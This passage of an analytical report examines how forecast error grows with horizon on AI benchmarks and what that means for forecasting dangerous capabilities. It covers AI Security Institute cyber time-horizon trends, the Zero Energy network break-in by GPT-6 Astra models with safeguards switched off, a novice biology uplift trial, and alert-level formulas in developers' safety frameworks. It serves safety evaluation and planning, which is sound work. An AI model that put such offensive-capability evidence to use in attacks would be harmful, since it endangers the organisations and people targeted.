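Errors measured in percentage points understate how much forecast error grows with the horizon, because scores can't exceed 100%. With an error of up to 1 logit, the actual score could be anywhere from 27% to 73% if the forecast was 50%, but only from 88% to 98% if the forecast was 95%. On a benchmark that rises by 2 logits a year, a 1-logit error equals six months of progress in both cases.

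Suppose a forecaster knows that the current score is 10% and expects it to rise by 1.5 logits a year, when the true rate is 2.

| Forecast horizon | True score | Forecast | Error in points | Forecast reaches the true score late by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 23% | 19% | 4 | 2 months |
| 12 months | 45% | 33% | 12 | 4 months |
| 18 months | 69% | 51% | 18 | 6 months |
| 24 months | 86% | 69% | 17 | 8 months |
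| 36 months | 98% | 91% | 7 | 12 months |
| 48 months | 99.7% | 98% | 2 | 16 months |

The error in points is largest midway through the rise in scores and then almost disappears, while the date error keeps growing. By month 48, nearly any forecast of continued progress would be within a few points of the actual score. If a backtest averages errors in points over many benchmarks, the result therefore depends heavily on how many of them are midway through their rise, and the average can shrink at long forecast horizons simply because the benchmarks have saturated.

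### How short the steep part can be

The example takes about 17 months to climb from 20% to 80%. Two recent benchmarks went much faster.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5% (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*). GPT-5 Pro scored 13% that autumn (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the corrected version.

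ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the model has to work out. ARC Prize, which runs it, released it in March 2026, when the leading models scored under 1%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* lists GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* gives the next record, 1.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the record after that, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* give the next two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November score.

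| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original | July 2025 | Best at launch | About 5% |
| | Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% |
| | Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| | 1 June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
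| | By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

A forecaster predicting the November score on ARC-AGI-3 six months ahead would have made the forecast in May, when the record was still below 1%. Any straight line fitted to the scores up to then, in percentage points, would have predicted a few per cent at most.

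Waiting for the climb to begin before forecasting helped only partly. A straight line through the logits of the 1 June and 24 July scores gives 85% for 3 September, about 22 points too high, and 99.7% for early November, about 21 points too high. The error in points hardly changed, but the error in dates more than tripled, because the line reached the September score about three weeks early and the November score more than ten weeks early. A straight line through the raw scores did better, giving 52% for September, ten points too low, and 89% for November, ten points too high.

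Forecasts for Tier 4 were also too low. In an undated reading from before GPT-6 Astra's result, Manifold's end-of-2026 prediction market, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, had a median between 60% and 70% and only a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more.

### Noise, ceilings and trend breaks

Noise in the scores causes error in the estimated slope, which matters more at longer forecast horizons. The original Tier 4 had 48 private problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of them in each of two runs, and eight across both runs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and Epoch AI marked three problems wrong because the model's software interface kept failing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the others, but Epoch AI found that this difference was not statistically significant.

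Faulty problems also lowered Tier 4's ceiling. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That puts the original ceiling near 62%, so a forecast of 97% on the original set would have been about 35 points too high even if it had predicted the models' ability correctly. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the correction raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

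With this ceiling, a logit line through the July and November 2025 scores matches later scores closely, but the match was lucky. The line gives 43% for March 2026 on the original set, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% at about that time, and 96% for September on the corrected set. Sampling noise in the two early scores alone gives the September forecast a standard error of about 2.3 logits. One standard error either way spans 72% to 99.6%, or five to six months earlier or later. Drawing the line in 2025 would also have required knowing the ceiling.

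Estimating a ceiling from a few points is riskier still. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured backtest error by the number of steps ahead rather than by calendar time. When a fit used at least eight to ten points, the median error was 0.02 to 0.03 at four to eight steps ahead. Fits to five points produced the worst errors, which reached 0.43 for a power law and 2.1 for a curve that levels off at a ceiling.

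Trend breaks cause the fastest growth in error. If the rate of progress changes by Δ at a time u after the forecast origin, the error at forecast horizon τ is Δ(τ − u). If such changes come at random, λ a year on average, with typical size δ and either sign equally likely, the expected squared error from them is

λδ²τ³/3,

which grows with the cube of the forecast horizon. Farmer and Lafond also point out that squared errors can grow faster than τ² when the drift varies, though the breaks in their own data weren't large or common enough to ruin the forecasts.

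The rate of progress on Ho and colleagues' capability index rose by 0.34 units a year in the 2024 trend break. If a change of that size happens once every three years, the typical forecast error is 0.11 units after one year and 0.58 after three. At the index's average rate of 0.55 units a year, those errors equal about two and a half months and thirteen months of progress.

The usual interval around a fitted line doesn't account for changes in the trend. Ho and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the average rate, but the rates before and after the break both lie outside it. They extrapolate to October 2028 and predict a task time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks that assumes the trend doesn't change again.

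The choice of curve also matters more at longer forecast horizons. In the Bayesian reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the dates given by the straight line and the quadratic are 10 months apart for one-month tasks and 31 months apart for 125-year tasks.

Some misses come from not specifying what to predict, rather than from forecasting errors. ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning between requests. In the METR reanalysis, the straight-line forecast for 80% success on one-month tasks moves from February 2029 to October 2030 if it concerns a random task of that length instead of one of average difficulty.

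### The record by forecast horizon

The table below collects results from earlier sections, with errors in months where the data allow. A forecast is "late" if it predicted that models would reach the observed level later than they did. The METR rows use the revised estimates, and the last figure in each row comes from the new tasks of November 2026.

| Forecast | Published in advance | Forecast horizon | Error |
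|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, six benchmarks, best two methods (Pimpale and colleagues) | No | From two months | 8 to 10 points |
| WeirdML, exponential through three models | No | 3, 14 and 20 months | 7, 3 and 4 months late |
| METR, doubling every seven months | Yes | 5, 8, 11 and 20 months | 8, 9, 14 and 13 months late |
| METR, doubling every four months | Yes | 5, 8, 11 and 20 months | 2, 2 and 3 months late, then 1 early |
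| MATH, Hypermind forecasters | Yes | 10 months | 38 points, or about three years late |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, Cotra | Yes | 11 months | At least 5 index points, or four months |
| Three agent benchmarks (Pimpale and colleagues) | Yes | 10 to 14 months for the dates | From 1 month early to about a year late |
| Five benchmarks, AI Digest survey | Yes | 12 months | From under 1 point to 20 points on the four scored in percentages |
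| Index of Ho and colleagues, line from September 2024 | No | 12 months | Slightly too low |
| Same index, rate from before April 2024 | No | 14 months | More than a year late |

The errors don't grow smoothly from row to row, which isn't surprising with so few forecasts on such different series. On WeirdML, the largest date error came at the shortest forecast horizon, because of o1-preview. On METR's series, the error in slope explains much of the growth in forecast error. If the true doubling time is 4.2 months, a forecast that assumes seven months falls behind by another two thirds of a month each month, and is 13 months behind after 20 months. The 8-month error after only five months is more than twice what the slope implies, so it must also reflect noise or a jump in level.

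There is very little evidence specific to six months, because Epoch AI used that forecast horizon mainly to rank curves.

Thomas and colleagues measured how well a fixed model's score on old questions predicts its score on newer ones. The errors grew steadily, without a sudden jump, as the gap widened from 1 month to 48, and the largest errors grew most. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems, the error in predicting a month's score more than doubled when the latest available score was 12 months old instead of 1 month old. Because each model was fixed, these errors don't include the effect of progress between models, which is the main source of error in forecasts of frontier scores.

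For forecasts from compute, the forecast horizon is the factor by which the target exceeds the largest model in the fit.

| Forecast | Factor of compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmarks from one training recipe (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 | 2.0 points on average, 5.6 at worst |
| Finnveden's curves, checked on PaLM and GPT-4 | About 8 each time | Average on the trend, several single benchmarks off it |
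| Final loss of the largest Delphi model (Marin) | 300 | 0.2% of the loss |
| Compute needed for a given loss (Mlodozeniec and Frei) | 300 | Well-fitting curves differ by factors of 14 to 146 |
| GSM8K score of the largest Delphi model (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 | 13 points with a sigmoid, under 3 with hints |

Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, compute grows by a factor of 6.7 in about two years and by a factor of 300 in about six. But no team keeps the same training recipe for six years, and the accurate results come from models that a single team trained with one recipe.

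Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, though estimates from different model families range from no change to fiftyfold. At fixed compute, their index would still rise by about 0.3 units a year. A forecast that assumed methods stay the same would therefore miss more than half of each year's progress, even if it predicted the growth of compute correctly.

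### Whether there is a typical limit

The record doesn't support a single limit in months, and how far ahead a forecast is useful depends on the series.

Curve-fitting has not been shown to be dependable at any forecast horizon for benchmarks whose scores are still near the floor. Forecasts made for ARC-AGI-3 in June 2026 and for MATH in August 2021 would have failed, or did fail, within a year, and the scores available at the time did not indicate how much scores would rise.

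When scores on a single benchmark are rising steeply and forecasters roughly know its ceiling, errors of around 10 points are normal for forecasts up to a few months ahead. For forecasts a year ahead, errors range from almost nothing to 20 points or more, and the benchmark may have saturated by then. Near the ceiling, the score becomes easy to predict at any horizon, but it is still hard to predict when models will gain the last few points.

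Capability indices and the logarithm of the task time horizon can be forecast further ahead because they have no ceiling. When forecasting a year ahead, a line with a recent slope typically predicted dates to within about four months, while a line with an outdated slope often predicted dates more than a year too late. The longest test covers twenty months, so there is no direct evidence about forecasts three or five years ahead.

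More generally, the formula τ + τ²/m suggests particular caution when the forecast horizon is longer than the period of data used to estimate the slope. The reasoning-model trend goes back only to late 2024, so by this guide a forecast made at the end of 2026 becomes much less reliable after about two years. That could happen sooner if the trend breaks again, which the formula assumes it won't.

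## What the record means for dangerous-capability forecasts

The forecasts tested so far mostly concern public benchmarks on which many models have scores. There is much less useful data for forecasting when a model will be able to carry out a serious cyberattack or help a beginner make a biological weapon. Testers run fewer models, change the conditions more often and don't always publish the results. Scores can stay at zero until shortly before a model gains the capability. The threshold that matters is also defined by possible harm, which no test measures directly.

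### Few models and changing conditions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, measures hacking ability with a version of the task time horizon: the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives estimated doubling times for this horizon of 8 months as of November 2025 and 4.7 months as of February 2026. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

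AISI puts the task time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, at 16 minutes. Reaching 8 hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, which by a rough calculation would have happened around the start of 2029 at the November rate and in August 2027 at the February rate. But in the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt. The forecast from the November rate was therefore more than two and a half years too late, and the one from the February rate more than a year too late. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, but starting from twice its time horizon would bring each date forward by only one doubling time.

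AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Like METR's interval around the seven-month trend, this check covered uncertainty about the past rate, not the chance that the rate would change. AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction.

The scores are comparable over time only because AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task time horizon. Attackers don't have to accept such a limit, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in larger tests. Other testers use different token limits and start their trends at different dates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the firm Lyptus Research that put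 the doubling time for cyber tasks at 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

Outsiders may also get the data late. AISI's February estimate was internal, and AISI published it only after the two new models had broken the trend. Jumps can also happen without a new release. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts to break into a simulated network that no model had beaten before.

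### Scores that stay at zero

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest simulated company network. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier networks and no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship model, failed every attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI had spent five months building the network, and its chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

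The models achieved this result under favourable conditions, so it doesn't show that a member of the public could use them to break into a real company. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

No curve fitted to earlier Zero Energy scores could have predicted this, because the only earlier score was zero and a single score can't establish a trend. A score of zero is also imprecise. A model that fails ten attempts out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

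A model can go from rarely completing an attack to usually completing it without a huge gain in ability. Suppose an attack requires 32 steps, as on one of AISI's easier networks. If a model completes each step with probability q, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability q³². A model that succeeds at 90% of steps completes 3% of attacks, and one that succeeds at 99% completes 72%. Going from 90% to 99% is a gain of 2.4 logits, or a little over a year of progress at 2 logits a year. Real models can retry a failed step, so the formula is only a rough approximation.

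Other tests of the same two models fit this explanation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges that involve real software and hardware.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite challenges | 0% | 0% | Unknown |
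| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% | 1.4 |

These gains are large for one generation of models, but a forecaster could at least have seen that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to score above the floor. The difficulty labels warrant some caution because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

Testers can get earlier warning of a dangerous capability by recording how far a model gets through a task. AISI already counts the average number of steps completed on its 32-step network, and step counts rise well before the first complete success. Giving the model hints that make a task easier also provides earlier warning. Neither method sets the threshold in advance, so someone still has to decide how many completed steps indicate a dangerous capability.

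### Thresholds that concern harm

OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI combines test results with expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so a forecaster has to predict that decision rather than a score.

AI Digest asked survey respondents whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge forecasting skill.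 A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

Epoch AI concludes that respondents had underestimated how much models could help non-experts with biological work, but a laboratory trial suggests the opposite. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the leading AI models of mid-2025, without safety filters, or only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

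Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Yet the researchers had picked the models for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and leading models outperform experts on several such tests.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because with so few successes it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

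Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much AI models help beginners, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The trial is limited because the researchers supplied all the materials and the models are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

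Forecasters had expected a much larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results were known.

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

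The virologists were furthest off, although they knew the work best. Forecasters underestimated OpenAI's biological rating for 2025 and overestimated how much AI helped beginners that year. The rating is OpenAI's judgement of what its models could do, while the trial measured what beginners achieved, so the two results are compatible. But a forecaster who moved both forecasts in the same direction to correct one error would have made the other worse.

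The remaining link is between what AI can do and the harm that results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI can, for example, match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

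Respondents to the survey by Parry and colleagues considered a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeed and 5% of those without it do. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Direct evidence that AI makes beginners five times as likely to succeed therefore roughly doubled their estimate, while a high test score raised the experts' estimate fivefold. The comparison is loose because the groups and the definitions of an outbreak differ, but it suggests that people disagree widely about what a given result implies. Benchmark backtests can't measure the error in those judgments.

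A better trial could narrow the uncertainty. After seeing the results, respondents expected 7% of people using AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. It would be hard to tell these rates apart with a trial of the same size, because the standard error would be about 3 percentage points.

### How much warning a score gives

Suppose that experts have agreed on a score that should count as dangerous. If scores rise in a straight line on the logit scale, the warning time is

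(logit of the threshold − logit of the latest score) / rate.

With a latest score of 30%, a threshold of 60% and a rate of 2 logits a year, the score would reach the threshold in (0.41 + 0.85) / 2 years, or about 7.5 months. The table changes one assumption at a time, then two together. The second and third rows show the effect of one standard error of noise on a 40-task test.

| Situation | Warning time |
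|---|---|
| As described | 7.5 months |
| True score is 23%, not 30% | 9.6 months |
| True score is 38%, not 30% | 5.4 months |
| Rate doubles to 4 logits a year | 3.8 months |
| Better tools would add 1 logit, raising the score to 54% | 1.5 months |
| Rate doubles and better tools add 1 logit | Three weeks |

In dangerous-capability forecasts, underestimating what attackers could get a model to do is a more damaging error than missing a trend break, so the effort put into testing the model matters at least as much as the curve fitted to the results.

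Scores also rise in steps, because developers release models at intervals. If they release a model every four months and scores rise by 2 logits a year, three successive models could score 30%, 46% and 62%. The second is 14 points below the 60% threshold, and the third is already past it.

### Turning past errors into an alert level

A developer can allow for forecast error by acting at a lower score. Let θ be the threshold in logits, r the fastest rate that seems plausible, L the time needed to prepare safeguards, Δ the time between tests, and m a margin for noise and weak testing. The worst case is a model that scores just below the alert level. The developer notices the rise only at the next test, after a time Δ, and then needs a further L to prepare. The alert level should therefore be at most

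θ − r(Δ + L) − m.

Suppose the threshold is 60%, preparation takes three months and the test is run every two months. If scores rise by 2 logits a year, the alert level is 39% with no margin. Allowing for a rise of 4 logits a year lowers it to 22%, and adding a margin of 0.4 logits for sampling noise lowers it to 16%.

The record supports allowing for the rate of progress to double when forecasting dangerous capabilities. Ho and colleagues found that progress on their index sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024. AISI's two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7, and METR's doubling times of seven and four months differ by about the same factor.

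By the same reasoning, the longest safe interval until the next test is the warning time minus the time needed to prepare. The table again assumes three months of preparation.

| Latest score | Re-test within, at 2 logits a year | Re-test within, at 4 logits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 months | 4.8 months |
| 20% | 7.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 30% | 4.5 months | Three weeks |
| 40% | 1.9 months | Prepare now |

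A score of zero has no logit, so the tester has to use the upper end of the score's confidence interval. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a score of 26%, which at the faster rate justifies waiting only about six weeks. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts would justify waiting almost nine months. Running more attempts on the current model can therefore extend the justified wait more than fitting a better curve would.

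How early to act also depends on the cost of preparing safeguards, F, and the loss from crossing the threshold without them, M. The developer should start once the probability of crossing too early exceeds F/M. Lines with a recent slope typically missed the date by four months when forecasting a year ahead. Suppose new forecasts are off by as much and their errors follow a normal distribution. If M is twice F, the developer should act when the forecast date is five months away, which covers the two months between tests and three of preparation. If M is twenty times F, it should act 11.6 months ahead, when the score is 18%. Some past forecasts were more than a year too late, so the normal distribution probably understates the risk.

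M is likely to be much larger than F. A false alarm leads a developer to pay for safeguards sooner than necessary and perhaps delay a release, but the developer can relax the safeguards later. A missed crossing gives people access to a dangerous model, and if its weights are public, nobody can recall it. If the experts in the biosecurity study are right, an increase in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

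A late response also leaves defenders less time. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models in cyber ability, and that the gap has since narrowed. Safeguards on the leading models don't protect against a later model released without them.

False alarms still do harm that the formula leaves out. If a developer raises an alarm every few months and nothing follows, its staff and the public will start to ignore the alarms.

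### What developers' frameworks require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published policies on dangerous capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to the calculation above. For each critical capability level, Google sets an "alert threshold" meant to show that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes this "safety buffer" inadequate, Google may test more often or change the threshold.

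The framework's section on risk assessment doesn't give the buffer's size in points or months, so outsiders can't check whether it would be enough if the rate doubled. Google does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, apart from some low-risk releases, rather than on a fixed schedule. It runs lighter checks after each round of later training. If a model sets off an alert but still seems far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold. That limits false alarms but leaves a lot to the company's discretion. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

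Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its thresholds in terms of real-world effects, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the policy relies on written arguments about safety. It also requires regular Risk Reports. When Anthropic introduced these in February 2026, it planned one every three to six months. At 4 logits a year, a benchmark score could rise from 30% to 60% between two reports.

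One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, can be met by a trend break. Anthropic would have to "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. That means double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models. Simulations by Ho and colleagues showed that such a change is hard to confirm quickly.

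The consequences of crossing a capability threshold have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless adequate safeguards were in place. The 2026 policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to unilaterally. A false alarm now does the company less harm, but a correct warning may also achieve less.

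OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how little notice there can be of dangerous capabilities. SiliconANGLE reports that, after a series of tests, the company announced it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI acted before it was certain, which is a kind of safety margin, but one that covers doubt about the current model and provides no advance warning about the next.

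### Whether short extrapolations are good enough

Supporters of extrapolation can point out that an early warning has to be right only a few months ahead. When lines with a recent slope were used to forecast a year ahead, they were usually off by no more than about four months, and a developer can set the alert level to allow for an error of that size. The alternatives have a poor record. Virologists overestimated the success rate of beginners with AI by 35 points, and AISI's own staff expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple trend. A fitted line also makes clear in advance what would count as a surprise, which expert opinion often doesn't.

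Critics reply that this accuracy comes from series that are poor guides to dangerous capabilities. The estimates for METR's tasks and the capability indices moved steadily because they combine many tasks, but a threshold for harm may depend on one ability that appears suddenly. In cyber, where people tried to track a dangerous capability, new models overtook two successive trends within about six months, and underestimating progress is more dangerous than overestimating it.

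Supporters of extrapolation propose wider margins and measures that rise earlier, such as completed steps. These help, but with a threshold of 60% and an alert level of 16%, the alarm is on for most of the period when scores rise fastest. The extrapolation then adds little, because testing every new model thoroughly would give nearly the same result. The width of the margin is also partly hindsight, since it is justified mainly by past accelerations.

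A different objection, based on the novice trial, is that a forecast can be right about the score and wrong about the danger. Supporters can answer that this error is a false alarm, which does less harm than a missed danger. That is reasonable for a single alarm, but less so if test scores overstate models' real assistance for years. Scores could also understate the danger if attackers with better tools get more out of a model than the testers did. Repeating the trial with current models would do more to settle how well scores reflect danger than any improvement in the curves.

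Neither side can use the accuracy of its short-term forecasts to support its long-term predictions of risk. Among participants in the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on questions that now have answers and views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

The critics' evidence is strongest against using a forecast as reassurance. If a trend suggests that models will reach a dangerous-capability threshold in three months, that is a good reason to prepare, because a false alarm does relatively little harm. But a forecast of two years is a poor reason to skip the next test. AISI's November 2025 trend would have put 8-hour cyber tasks about three years away, and a model completed them within months.
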